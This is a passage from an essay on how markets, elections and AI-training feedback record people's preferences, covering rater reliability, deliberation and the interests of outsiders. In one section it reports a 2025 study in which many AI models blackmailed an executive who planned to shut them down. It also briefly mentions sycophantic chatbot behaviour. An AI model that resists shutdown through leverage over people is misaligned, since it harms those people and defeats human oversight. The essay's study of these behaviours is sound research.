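Some later work also looks at how preferences change. Kanwal and Tran want developers to limit AI's influence so that people's values change only in ways they endorse on reflection, and not through manipulation. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes between legitimate changes in moral preferences, such as those that come from thinking a case through, and changes a developer may want to ignore. Both approaches require evidence about why somebody's preference changed, and a list of pairwise comparisons doesn't provide it.

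Ignoring changes in people's preferences also carries a risk. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that if many people use assistants fitted to their past preferences, a society's values may evolve more slowly.

### When AI systems supply the signal

In all these cases, people make the judgments themselves, but AI agents can now make some of them on people's behalf. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes two ways shopping agents could go wrong. An agent may buy things its user likes less than what she would have chosen herself. And if many agents make the same mistakes, prices may stop reflecting what people want.

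Suppose 500 of a town's 1,000 shoppers prefer rye and 500 prefer white bread, and each shopper's agent has a 10 percent chance of buying the wrong loaf. On average, 50 people who wanted rye get white and 50 who wanted white get rye, so the baker still sells about 500 of each. Now suppose the agents share a bias and err only toward white bread, perhaps because a seller has found a way to influence them. The baker sells about 450 rye loaves and 550 white ones, and plans next month's baking around a preference for white bread that the shoppers don't have.

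Agents can also compare prices quickly and cheaply, so shoppers may still be better off. Hadfield and Koh's argument is theoretical and doesn't establish how often real agents err. But if a few companies' AI models shop for millions of people, their mistakes are unlikely to be independent.

Voters who ask AI models for advice face a similar problem. Newspapers often endorse opposing candidates, but if millions of voters ask the same chatbot, any slant in its answers reaches all of them. The issues it lists first can affect how voters compare the candidates, even if it doesn't recommend anyone. Voters still mark their own ballots and can ignore the advice, whereas someone who leaves her shopping to an AI agent may never see the alternatives.

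When AI models act as raters, no person judges the individual answers. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that AI models tended to score their own writing above text that human raters considered equally good. A developer who trains one AI model on another's ratings could therefore reinforce a style that no person preferred.

### Speed, personalization and rivals

A television campaign can take months to plan and shows everyone the same message, whereas a chatbot can answer each person's objections as she raises them. The GPT-4o update changed how ChatGPT talked to its users within two days. Hackenburg's experiments suggest personal details add little to a political argument. But the experiment with simulated users suggests personalization can be dangerous when it helps an AI model find the people who are easiest to manipulate.

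The presence of rivals probably matters more. Coca-Cola's advertising competes with Pepsi's, and a candidate's opponent has good reason to expose a false claim. Hayek relied on such competition when he denied that producers determine wants. A chatbot usually talks to its user with no rival present. The user can switch to another company's chatbot, but if most users reward agreement, every company has a reason to supply agreement.

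Sahoo (2026) argues in *Memetic Capture* that AI's influence on culture goes unnoticed because people judge the change by values that AI has given them. This is too strong as a general claim. Most TikTok users in the experiment described earlier wanted the platform gone from their campus, and user feedback helped OpenAI recognize the GPT-4o problem within days. The ChatGPT users, however, could compare the update with the version they had used the week before. If the same change had arrived in small steps over two years, many of them might not have noticed it.

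## How far expressed choices lie from considered judgment

People can choose badly even when nobody has tried to influence them. A man who buys a large coffee at six in the evening may not know how long caffeine lasts. To say how far his purchase is from his considered judgment, we need an account of what he would have chosen on reflection, and economists and philosophers have proposed several.

### Three accounts of a better choice

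The economist John Harsanyi, in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, distinguished a person's *manifest* preferences, which her behavior shows, from her *true* preferences, which she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. His later paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* calls the latter *informed preferences*. Its example is Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for drug B because he wrongly believes it works best. His informed preference is for drug A, which would actually help him.

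Harsanyi held that only a person's own preferences determine what is good for him, so in his theory considered judgment and interest coincide. If an addict concludes after careful thought that he would be better off without the drug, quitting is in his interest even if he keeps taking it. A dying patient may conclude that he is better off with painkillers, but Freud refused strong ones in his last illness because he preferred to think clearly, even in pain.

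Nobody can observe an informed preference, as Harsanyi acknowledged. Ron's is easy to infer because he wants to get well and the only remaining question is medical. It is much harder to infer what a voter would think of a trade agreement if she had read everything relevant to it.

The political theorist Robert Goodin uses a person's other preferences to correct the ones she expresses, which he calls *laundering* preferences. A smoker who keeps trying to quit has a preference about her own preferences, and this gives a government some reason to discount her cigarette purchases. A driver who won't wear a seat belt may have plans for the next thirty years that depend on his staying alive. The corrections come from the smoker's and the driver's own preferences, but somebody else has to decide which of their conflicting preferences is deeper.

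Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to do without hidden preferences. Under their rule, one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose that on Sunday Maya plans to read a novel on Tuesday evening instead of scrolling through social media, but on Tuesday she scrolls. She never does her tax return when she could do either of those. The rule ranks reading and scrolling above the tax return, but doesn't rank them against each other.

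Maya's choices on Sunday and Tuesday can't settle which of them should count. Many people would favor Sunday's choice because she wasn't facing temptation. Bernheim and Rangel reply that somebody else could favor Tuesday's because she could feel then what scrolling was worth to her. Asking her in advance which choice should count doesn't help, because she again wouldn't be facing temptation when she answered.

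Bernheim and Rangel would discard a choice only if other evidence shows that the person misunderstood her options. American visitors to Britain are sometimes hit by cars because they look left before crossing, although the traffic comes from the right. Stepping into the road doesn't show that they wanted to be hit, because they thought it was clear. The same reasoning applies to Ron's drug and the evening coffee, but not to Maya's choices, because she understood her options on both days.

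### Choices that aren't about one's own good

Harsanyi also excluded sadism, envy and malice from the preferences that should count, even if they would survive full information and careful thought. This exclusion can't be the correction of a mistake, since a sadist may not have made one. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that every such correction brings in values from outside the preferences themselves. Somebody has to decide what counts as full information or as a distorting condition, and a list of preferences doesn't settle that.

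They are right, but some of these decisions are much less controversial than others. Almost everyone would agree that the pedestrian made a mistake, but far fewer would agree that Maya did.

The economist Amartya Sen made a more basic objection in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools". He complains that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to describe his interests, his welfare, his idea of what should be done and his actual behavior, and he says that someone who had no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool" (quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006).

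*Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes Sen's example of the difference between sympathy and commitment. If learning that someone is being tortured makes you sick, your concern is *sympathy*, and stopping the torture makes you better off. If learning of it doesn't make you feel worse, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, your concern is *commitment*. A person who acts from commitment may knowingly choose what is worse for her. More information and reflection would not bring her choice closer to her own interest, because she wasn't aiming at it. A voter could accept higher egg prices under a cage ban out of commitment and gain nothing herself, but an economist would record the extra cost as a measure of her benefit.

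Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, accept that welfare isn't the satisfaction of preferences, since people act for others and on false beliefs, but they defend preferences as fallible evidence of welfare. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, objects that they haven't yet shown this evidence to be reliable. It is probably more reliable for some choices than for others. Someone who has bought the same rye loaf every week for a year probably knows whether she likes it, but someone buying a year's gym membership may not know whether she will like it.

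### Purchases that people would take back

In a 2006 study, Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs. Members who paid a flat fee of more than $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average, so each visit cost them over $17. Ten-visit passes at $10 a visit would have saved them about $600 on average over their membership. The most likely explanation is that they expected to exercise more than they did. Some may have chosen the flat fee to make themselves go more often, since each visit would cost nothing extra.

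In a more direct test of social media, published in 2020, Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow paid a random group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day. The group reported slightly higher well-being than users who stayed, but knew less about the news. After the experiment, they used Facebook less and asked for less money to give it up again.

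If these users had known at the start what Facebook was worth to them, a month without it shouldn't have lowered the price they put on it. The social media trap described earlier can't explain the change, because nearly all their friends had stayed on the platform.

In a 2022 study of about 2,000 smartphone users, Allcott, Gentzkow and Lena Song let some participants limit their own future screen time. These participants cut their use of social media and similar apps by about 16 percent. People content with their scrolling would have had no reason to restrict it. The researchers estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use. In this estimate they side with Sunday's Maya, since they count any use beyond what people had wanted in advance as a problem.

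Social media platforms usually choose which posts to show based on clicks, replies and time spent. In 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users about posts that its engagement-based algorithm had picked for them and about the newest posts from accounts they followed. The political posts the algorithm picked were angrier and more hostile to the other side, and users did not prefer them to the newest ones. When the researchers ranked posts by what users said they wanted, the anger fell, but the ranking may also have shown people more posts from their own side. What people say they want from a feed may therefore differ from what they would want on reflection.

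These researchers chose gyms and social media because they expected to find self-control problems there. The results show that paying customers and keen users can be wrong about what they will value, but not how common such errors are among purchases in general.

### Why a voter may not study

A voter has less reason than a shopper to find out what she is choosing. The economist Anthony Downs explained why in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Let $V$ be how much better one option is for her than the other, $\Delta q$ the amount by which studying raises her chance of picking it, and $p$ the chance that her choice decides what she gets. The value of studying is

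$$p \times \Delta q \times V$$

Suppose ten hours of research would raise a buyer's chance of picking the better of two used cars from 60 to 80 percent, and the better car is worth $5,000 more to her. Her choice decides which car she gets, so $p$, the probability that her choice is decisive, is 1 and the research is worth $1,000. Now suppose ten hours of research would improve her choice between two presidential candidates by the same amount, and the better candidate would also leave her $5,000 better off. If her vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election, the research is worth a hundredth of a cent. Political scientists call the decision not to do it *rational ignorance*.

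The calculation changes if she cares about other people. If the better candidate would leave 300 million people better off by $1,000 each, the ten hours of study are worth an expected $6,000 to the country. Even if she values a stranger's dollar at only two cents, those hours are worth $120 to her. So studying can be rational for a voter who cares about others, even though self-interest gives her almost no reason to do it.

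Harsanyi used a similar case to argue that good intentions aren't enough. Suppose 1,000 people strongly support a measure and 800 will vote against it. If supporters vote only when they expect their own vote to be decisive, hardly any will vote and the measure will fail. It will pass if they all follow the rule that is best for them as a group, which is for all 1,000 to vote. The first half of the argument is too pessimistic, since a small chance of deciding a large benefit can justify a trip to the polls. But a shared rule may well be a more dependable motive than a calculation, for studying as well as for voting.

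Voters can also manage with less information than Downs's argument might suggest. In 1988, Californians voted on five complicated insurance measures. The political scientist Arthur Lupia found that voters who knew little about the details, but knew which measures the insurance industry supported, voted much as well-informed voters did. This shortcut works when a familiar group has an obvious stake, but it would be less useful on a question that divides experts and that no familiar group has taken up.

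### What voters think after a weekend of study

The political scientist James Fishkin designed the *deliberative poll* to find out what the public would think if it had a good opportunity to consider an issue. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens and invite them to a meeting, usually over a weekend. Participants receive briefing papers that people on different sides have checked for balance. They discuss the issue in small groups with trained moderators, but are not asked to reach agreement. They also question experts and politicians, and then answer the original survey again.

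In September 2019, more than 500 registered American voters met in Texas for a deliberative poll called America in One Room. Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to enter legally fell from 79 to 40 percent. Democratic support for giving every newborn a government-funded savings bond fell from 62 to 21 percent. These were among the largest changes. A control group answered the same surveys without attending, so news events that weekend can't explain the difference.

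It is harder to tell which part of the weekend changed people's minds. They may have learned facts, heard better arguments, or softened their views after sharing meals with people who disagreed. The organizers also chose the topics and approved the briefing papers, so their judgment of what is relevant helps define what counts as an informed opinion.

Researchers disagree about how long the effects last. Skeptics expect opinions to drift back once people return to their usual news and friends. Fishkin and colleagues found that about a year after the weekend, participants still differed from the control group in how they intended to vote and how they voted, which the researchers attribute to greater political engagement. This is good evidence that the weekend had a lasting effect, but weaker evidence that people kept their new opinions on immigration or savings bonds.

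Even if the opinions faded, they might have been closer to considered judgment than the ones that replaced them, since people forget good reasons as well as bad ones. But an election records what voters think on the day, so it would miss an opinion that had already faded.

### What raters can judge in a few minutes

In the 2017 experiments that established the current form of RLHF, people compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots or games, taking three to five seconds per comparison. Text takes longer to compare, but in 2023 Bloomberg reported that contractors reviewing answers from Google's chatbot Bard sometimes had as little as three minutes per task. At 240 words a minute, reading two 300-word answers would take two and a half of those minutes, leaving thirty seconds to check the facts and decide.

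Raters often disagree with each other. InstructGPT's raters picked the same answer about 73 percent of the time. In Anthropic's early research, workers and the company's researchers agreed about 63 percent of the time, when coin flips would give 50. Suppose every comparison has a right answer and each rater independently finds it with probability $q$. Two raters then agree with probability

$$q^2+(1-q)^2$$

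which implies that each rater is right about 84 percent of the time if they agree on 73 percent of comparisons, and 75 percent of the time if they agree on 63 percent.

This calculation can mislead in both directions. Two raters who want different things may disagree without either making an error. If every rater prefers the longer answer without checking it, they will agree perfectly but may often be wrong.

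Several studies suggest that raters share such habits. In 2023, Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji wrote answers with different kinds of flaws and found that people rated answers with factual errors above ones that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. In 2024, Tom Hosking and colleagues reported that people noticed fewer factual errors in answers with an assertive tone.

Training can strengthen a bias toward long answers. Prasann Singhal and colleagues found in 2023 that much of the improvement in reward scores during RLHF came from longer answers. When they rewarded only length, they reproduced most of RLHF's gains on later tests. Whitfill and Slocum cite this and similar work as evidence that preference-based measures often reward length, polish and flattery, sometimes despite factual errors. They propose asking raters how much an improvement is worth, but this would help only if raters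 notice the errors.

### Paid strangers and users

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether she can end her lease early. She can tell whether an answer fits her situation, and a housing lawyer can tell whether it is correct. A contractor with no legal training and three minutes to compare the answers would find it hard to judge either, so he may choose the one that is longer or sounds more confident.

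The tenant also has a stake in the answer, which gives her a reason to read it closely. But she may favor an answer because it says she can leave, while a stranger rating the answers has no such wish. He may also have instructions to put accuracy before style, which help if he has the time and knowledge to follow them.

In 2024, the operators of the voting site Chatbot Arena compared its visitors' votes with the judgments of outside experts. They gave the experts a sample of visitors' questions and the answers, and asked them to check the facts with a search engine, which took three to five minutes per comparison. Visitors agreed with the experts 72 to 83 percent of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79 to 90 percent of the time. Visitors therefore did nearly as well as the experts, but every comparison set a leading model against a weaker one, so many were probably easy.

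Users also respond to style. When the site's operators adjusted their scores for length and formatting, several models changed rank, and length had the largest effect. Users may still hold some of these preferences after reflection, since headings can make a long answer easier to use. Removing every effect of formatting is therefore right only if none of the formatting helped.

The tenant is therefore the better judge of whether an answer addressed her problem, while a stranger with expertise and enough time is the better judge of whether it was true. Raters who label quickly and for little pay, without that expertise, have neither advantage, although their labels may be good enough for choosing between two poems.

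### The case against aiming at preferences

Giving raters more time and better instructions would still only record their preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target for AI models, however well developers measure them. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, which a label of "A over B" leaves out. Some values are also hard to place on a common scale. A woman who must choose between a career abroad and caring for her father may not rank either above the other, but a reward model has to give each a score.

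Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object to how developers explain errors. The usual model, called Bradley-Terry when there are two options, treats bad choices as random deviations from what the person wants, but real errors are often systematic, like the preference for confident answers. Developers also can't separate a person's errors from her goals using her choices alone. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that the same behavior fits both someone who pursues her goals sensibly and someone who has the opposite goals and always acts against them. Ruling out the second description requires an assumption that doesn't come from the data.

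Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. A student might prefer a chatbot that writes her take-home exam, but a good tutor would explain the material and let her write it. Raters could then judge whether an answer meets the standard rather than which answer they like. People will disagree about the standards too, so the problem of combining their views remains.

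Alignment researchers have mostly not taken up this criticism. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. The sample probably overstates the pattern, because it consists of papers that cite four early works, most of them about training on human feedback.

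Edelman and colleagues extend the case to markets and democracies. A platform reduces a user's wish for real connection to a count of daily users, and the market reduces that count to quarterly revenue, with more of what she wanted lost at each step. Votes don't record people's reasons, and groups that disagree about free speech and content moderation would need those reasons to find a compromise. Edelman and colleagues consider written principles too loose, since an instruction to be helpful doesn't settle what to do about the take-home exam.

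*Thick models of value* are a proposed way to record what people value and why, in a structured form that would separate lasting values from impulses, addictions and slogans. In a market, an AI intermediary could bargain on behalf of thousands of customers and pay a gym based on its members' lasting vitality instead of paying a monthly fee. In a democracy, AI representatives could use a record of citizens' values to negotiate over a project when companies' AI systems move too fast for a public vote.

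These proposals remain mostly untested. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical" and list few existing implementations. Somebody would have to measure the gym members' vitality, and a gym paid according to the result would have a reason to turn away people who are ill.

Thick models also introduce values. One version leaves out "acquiring wealth" because wealth is only a means to other things. That rule limits what people can say they value, although Edelman and colleagues compare such rules to a grammar, which limits a sentence's form but not its meaning. Their objection to informed preferences therefore applies to thick models too, though the assumptions in thick models are stated openly and so are easier to dispute.

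### Collecting reflective judgments

*Moral Graph Elicitation*, by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, is the most developed example that Edelman and colleagues describe. An AI model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants first wanted the chatbot to tell her that the Bible forbids abortion. After reflection, they cared whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience and connect the choice to her own faith.

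Participants then judge whether a person who moves from one value to another in that situation has become wiser. The researchers combine these judgments into a network to look for the values that people consider wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is encouraging, but people can find a process fair without thinking more clearly. An interviewer that turns a religious instruction into a concern for mentors may have helped the person find what she cared about or replaced it with something milder.

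The *Habermas Machine*, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, looks for statements that a divided group can accept. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in 2024 after experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain. It works in several steps:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question.
2. A language model drafts several statements for the whole group.
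3. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick some for the group to consider.
4. Members rank those statements and criticize the winner, and the language model revises it.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterward. The mediators were other participants, not professionals, so the comparison doesn't show that the machine would beat a skilled negotiator. Unlike an ordinary majority vote, its revised statements also gave weight to members who had disagreed with the first version.

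Unlike people in a deliberative poll, the participants never spoke to one another or questioned an expert. The machine worked from their opinions and did not check the facts behind them, so a group could endorse a statement based on a mistake all its members shared.

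## People with no purchase, ballot or rating

Firms, governments and AI models all affect outsiders. For example, smoke from a bakery's oven may drift into the home of a family that has no dealings with the baker, and the bakery's accounts don't show it. Outsiders include bystanders like this family, people whom the rules exclude (such as children and foreigners in an election), people not yet born, and animals.

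A poor shopper has less influence than a rich one, but people who don't buy, vote or rate have none unless a participant acts for them. The table lists participants who might do so.

| Group | In a market | In an election | In rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystanders | Themselves, if they can bargain or sue | Themselves, if they are citizens | Raters, if told to consider harm to others |
| Children | Parents who shop for them | Parents and other voters | Raters, if told to consider children |
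| Foreigners | Themselves, as customers | Voters who care about them | Raters from their country, if the developer hires any |
| Future people | Owners who hope to sell to later buyers | Voters who care, and a few special officials | Raters, if told to consider the future |
| Animals | Shoppers who care about them | Voters who care about them | Raters, if told to consider animals |

### Smoke from the bakery

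An *externality* is a cost or benefit that a transaction imposes on people who aren't part of it. Suppose a rye loaf costs $5 to make and sells for $6 to a customer who would have paid $6.30. The baker gains $1 and the customer gains 30 cents. If the smoke from baking the loaf does $2 of harm to the neighbors, the sale causes a net loss of 70 cents, but the baker still makes a profit.

The British economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that governments tax such activities by the amount of harm they cause. With a $2 tax, the loaf costs the baker $7, so he stops selling to this customer but still sells to one who would pay $8. The tax also gives him a reason to reduce the smoke. If a filter removes it for 50 cents a loaf, he will buy one to avoid the tax, and he can then sell to the first customer again.

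Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the baker and his neighbors might reach the same result without a tax. If the law allows the smoke, the neighbors can pay for the filter, which costs 50 cents a loaf and saves them $2. If the law gives them a right to clean air, the baker has to pay for the filter, so it gets installed either way. Coase stressed that this works only when bargaining takes little time and money. One family can negotiate with the baker directly, but 500 households may each wait for the others to pay, as with the street lamp described earlier.

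People born in 2126 can't pay a power company to burn less coal today, so the bargain Coase described is impossible. A government can tax the coal on their behalf, but it has to guess what avoiding the harm will be worth to them, and the voters who pay the tax may see little of the benefit.

Markets serve future people when an owner can profit from doing so. A 60-year-old forester may plant oaks that need a century to mature, because a younger forester will buy them half-grown and can later sell them in turn. But nobody owns the climate, so nobody profits from passing it on in good condition.

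### What a harm in 2126 is worth today

Governments and firms usually convert future costs into present ones with a *discount rate*, $r$. A harm of $H$ dollars in $t$ years then counts today as

$$\frac{H}{(1+r)^t}$$

A harm of $1 million in 100 years counts as about $370,000 today at a discount rate of 1 percent, $52,000 at 3 percent and $1,150 at 7 percent.

One argument for discounting is that $52,000 invested at 3 percent would grow to $1 million in a century, enough to compensate the victims. This works only if somebody invests the money and leaves it alone for 100 years. It also works only for harms that money can repair, and an early death is not one of them.

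Another argument is that future people will probably be richer, so a dollar will matter less to them. The economist Frank Ramsey's work of 1928 led to the standard formula

$$r=\delta+\eta g$$

Here $g$ is the growth rate of income and $\eta$ measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. If income grows by 1.5 percent a year and $\eta$ is 1.3, which is within the range Layard and colleagues estimated, $\eta g$ is about 2 percent.

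The remaining term, $\delta$, discounts people's well-being merely because they live later. At 1 percent a year, one death today counts as much as 2.7 deaths a century from now. Ramsey considered such discounting ethically indefensible. Some economists accept a very small $\delta$ to allow for the chance that humanity dies out first, which justifies doubting that future people will exist but not caring less about them if they do.

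People alive now choose the discount rate applied to future costs and benefits. The US government's standard rates for judging regulations were 3 and 7 percent until 2023, when the Biden administration adopted 2 percent. The Trump administration restored the older rates in 2025.

### Should everyone affected have a vote?

According to the *all-affected principle*, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The principle explains why it seems wrong for landowners alone to set everyone's taxes. It also implies that farmers in Bangladesh, whose fields may flood as the sea rises, should have a say in American energy policy.

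The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it is hard to apply, because who is affected depends on what is decided. A new dam would affect villages downstream, but only if the voters approve it. The electorate would therefore have to include everyone whom any possible choice might affect. Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that this would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. Equal votes would also suit such an electorate badly, because some people would have much more at stake than others. One person might lose her home and another only a pleasant view.

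People cannot settle by vote who gets to vote, because somebody must first decide who takes part in that vote. On this *boundary problem*, Stephanopoulos (2025), in *Give Young Adults the Vote*, quotes the political theorist Frederick Whelan, who argues that democracy is a way for a group to make decisions, so the group must be defined first.

A narrower principle would include everyone who must obey the laws. This covers children and resident foreigners but leaves out the Bangladeshi farmers. New Zealand partly applies this principle by letting permanent residents vote in national elections after a year in the country. Foreigners abroad at least have governments that can negotiate for them, unlike future people and animals.

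### Votes for parents

Kleinfeld and Sachs (2025) point out in *Give Parents the Vote* that children make up 23 percent of American citizens. They propose that parents, who already look after their children's interests in other matters, also cast ballots for them.

Stephanopoulos objects that parents are on average more conservative than their children and would often vote against what the children want. His alternative is to give the extra votes to young adults, whose opinions are closer to children's. In a neighborhood with 150 children and 100 eligible voters under 30, each of those voters would cast 2.5 votes.

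The disagreement is partly about whether a proxy should serve a child's preferences or her interests. The surveys Stephanopoulos relies on covered 13- to 17-year-olds. A toddler has no opinion about taxes, but she has an interest in a safe nursery, and her parents probably know more about that than a student down the street. The objection is stronger for a 16-year-old who has political opinions, but she could express them herself if she were allowed to vote.

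In *It Takes a Village . . . but Let the Teenagers Vote*, the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin (2025) proposes a voting age of 14 but rejects extra votes for anyone. He argues that each voter should choose what is best for the whole community and is entitled to an equal vote. In a reply to their critics, Kleinfeld and Sachs (2025) note that his proposal makes no further provision for younger children.

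Experiments give little reason to expect much from proxy ballots for future people. *Proxy Voting for Future Generations* (2023) put 54 visitors to a Japanese university festival into groups of three. Two members voted on how to divide money with the third, who represented the future and had no vote:

- 1,400 yen for each voter and 600 for the third member
- 1,000 yen for everyone
- 600 yen for each voter and 1,400 for the third member

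When one voter in each group received an extra ballot to cast for the third member, the first option's share of the vote fell only from 53 to 48 percent, which could easily be chance. Five of the 18 proxies used the extra ballot for the option that paid them most. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect, and some people may have chosen the first option because it also had the largest total. But the paper also describes an online experiment with 2,000 parents, in which extra votes on behalf of children reduced the amount the group donated to causes meant to improve the future.

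### Speaking for people not yet born

Future Design, a Japanese research program, has living people represent future generations. Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues had small groups choose between taking more money now and leaving more for the next group. In some groups, one member acted as an "imaginary future generation" and negotiated with the others. About 60 percent of participants in those groups chose to leave more for the next group, compared with 28 percent in groups without such a negotiator. The town of Yahaba has used a similar method, asking some residents to make plans as if they lived in 2060.

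Having someone negotiate for future people may work better than giving voters an extra ballot to cast for them, because a negotiator has to argue for future people aloud, while a voter can quietly use both ballots for herself. This is only a plausible guess, since the experiments differed in other ways too.

Ordinary voting can also protect future people if most voters care about them. In *Cooperating with the future*, groups of five shared a pool of 100 units, which refilled for the next group only if they took no more than 50. If three members take 10 each and two take 20 each, they take 70 in total and the next group gets nothing. If they instead vote and everyone receives the median amount, each gets 10 and the pool refills. Voting lets the majority restrain the minority, much as California's voters did with caged eggs, but it fails when the majority is selfish.

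Some parliaments have appointed officials to represent future people. *Democratic Governance for the Future* (Rose and Hoffmann, 2026) lists Israel, Hungary and Wales among its examples. Israel's commission lasted for one five-year term, until 2006. Hungary's independent ombudsman, Sándor Fülöp, resigned in 2012 after a reform made him a deputy in a larger office, according to that office's page *The Role of the Ombudsman* (AJBH).

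Wales still has a commissioner and a Future Generations Act. But the Welsh parliament's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026) reports a committee's finding that public bodies still put short-term budgets first and that the act can't be used to hold them to account. Future people can't punish legislators who close such an office or leave it weak.

### What two answers on a screen don't show

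Suppose a café owner asks a chatbot for five reviews claiming that customers found mold in a rival bakery's bread. Answer A supplies them. Answer B refuses and offers to write an honest advertisement for the café. A rater who asks which answer the café owner would prefer picks A, without seeing the baker who loses customers.

Developers can instead ask a rater about harm. In its early research, Anthropic collected separate judgments of which answer was more helpful and which was more harmful. Coyne describes a 2022 project in which DeepMind asked raters whether answers broke specific rules, such as a ban on threatening statements. These *harmlessness labels* let a rater object to an answer on behalf of a baker she will never meet.

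The developer then has to combine the two judgments, for example by scoring each answer as

$$\text{helpfulness}+w\times\text{harmlessness}$$

If A scores 2 points higher on helpfulness and B scores 3 points higher on harmlessness, B wins whenever $w$ is above two thirds. The weight $w$ works like Pigou's tax, because it lowers an answer's score for the harm it does to outsiders. As with the tax, somebody has to set the rate and estimate the harm. A rater can easily imagine what fake reviews do to a baker, but she may overlook a harm that affects many people slightly or appears only years later.

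Written rules can also account for outsiders' interests. Anthropic's constitution distinguishes the people Claude acts for, such as users, from others whose interests it should consider. If Claude negotiates for a user, for example, it should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing it. Claude should also weigh animal welfare and harm to third parties and non-human beings. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) aims to prevent serious harm "to users or others", but OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* names OpenAI, developers and users as the sources of instructions. These rules can protect outsiders without giving them a say in what the model does.

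### How AI models treat outsiders

Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this protection is uneven. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues described earlier, flattering answers made people less willing to make amends after a quarrel, which harmed someone outside the conversation. In 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues put 16 AI models in charge of email at a fictional company, and many of them blackmailed an executive who planned to shut them down. Instructions not to use personal information as leverage made blackmail rarer but did not stop it. The contrived scenario left the models few other options, but the result shows that a written rule doesn't guarantee good behavior.

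In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues tested how models judge the treatment of animals. They used 1,003 statements that they classed as *speciesist*, meaning that the statements discriminate against animals because of their species. In one statement, the speaker loves a new pigskin jacket. The models recognized 86 percent of the statements as speciesist but called only 34 percent morally wrong. They condemned the use of animals for fur 49 percent of the time and for meat 28 percent of the time.

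Many people don't think buying a leather jacket is wrong, so the 34 percent isn't clearly an error. The more important finding is that the models roughly followed Western custom. In a separate writing task, they often made excuses for harm to farmed animals but refused to do so for other animals. The models therefore show about as much concern for pigs as the people whose writing and ratings trained them do.

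*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models, acting as travel agents, would avoid attractions that harm animals when nobody mentioned animals. Customers asked for things like an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided harmful attractions 64.7 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 did so 19 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for choosing at random.

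The researchers had made the harmful attraction the closest match to each request, so the models may have scored low more because they were trying to serve the customer than because they were indifferent to bulls. Even so, bystanders in a market get hurt in the same way, by sellers serving their customers. The models' scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points when the researchers told them they worked for a travel company that valued people, animals and places, without telling them which trips to avoid.

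### Depending on whoever writes the instructions

Rater labels and written rules have an advantage over prices and votes here. Hens can't buy anything and people living in 2126 can't vote now, but a developer can ask raters right away which of two answers would be worse for either group, without needing a new law or the consent of people who benefit from the harm.

In the travel experiment, a short description of the company's values changed what happened to the animals. A company that sells bullfight tickets could write a description that leads to worse treatment. Later training can also remove protection unintentionally. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a small model on about 3,000 documents that linked good AI systems with compassion for animals. The model scored 77 percent on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40 percent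 for a model trained on sample conversations. This advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

Outsiders depend on insiders in markets and elections too, since legislators set pollution taxes and voters pass cage bans. But repealing a tax or a ban usually takes a public decision that opponents can contest, while a developer can quietly lower the weight on harmlessness or change raters' weights. Labels are therefore the easiest way to include outsiders, but also the least secure. Published rules help somewhat, because researchers can check whether a model follows them.

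Conitzer and colleagues suggest that small children and animals may need "dedicated others" to represent them in the feedback. For hens, this could be a scientist who studies their behavior. Researchers have measured how heavy a door a hen will push to reach a nest, which is better evidence of how strongly she wants the nest than an ordinary rater's guess. But the developer would appoint the representative and could dismiss them, so the representative would need the kind of protection that Hungary's ombudsman lost.

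## Exit, voice and the timing of feedback

Suppose a bakery's rye bread gets worse. One customer switches to another shop, while a second stays and tells the baker that the crust has gone soft. In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman called the first response *exit* and the second *voice*. People use exit when they leave a firm, organization or country that performs badly, and voice when they complain or take part in order to improve it.

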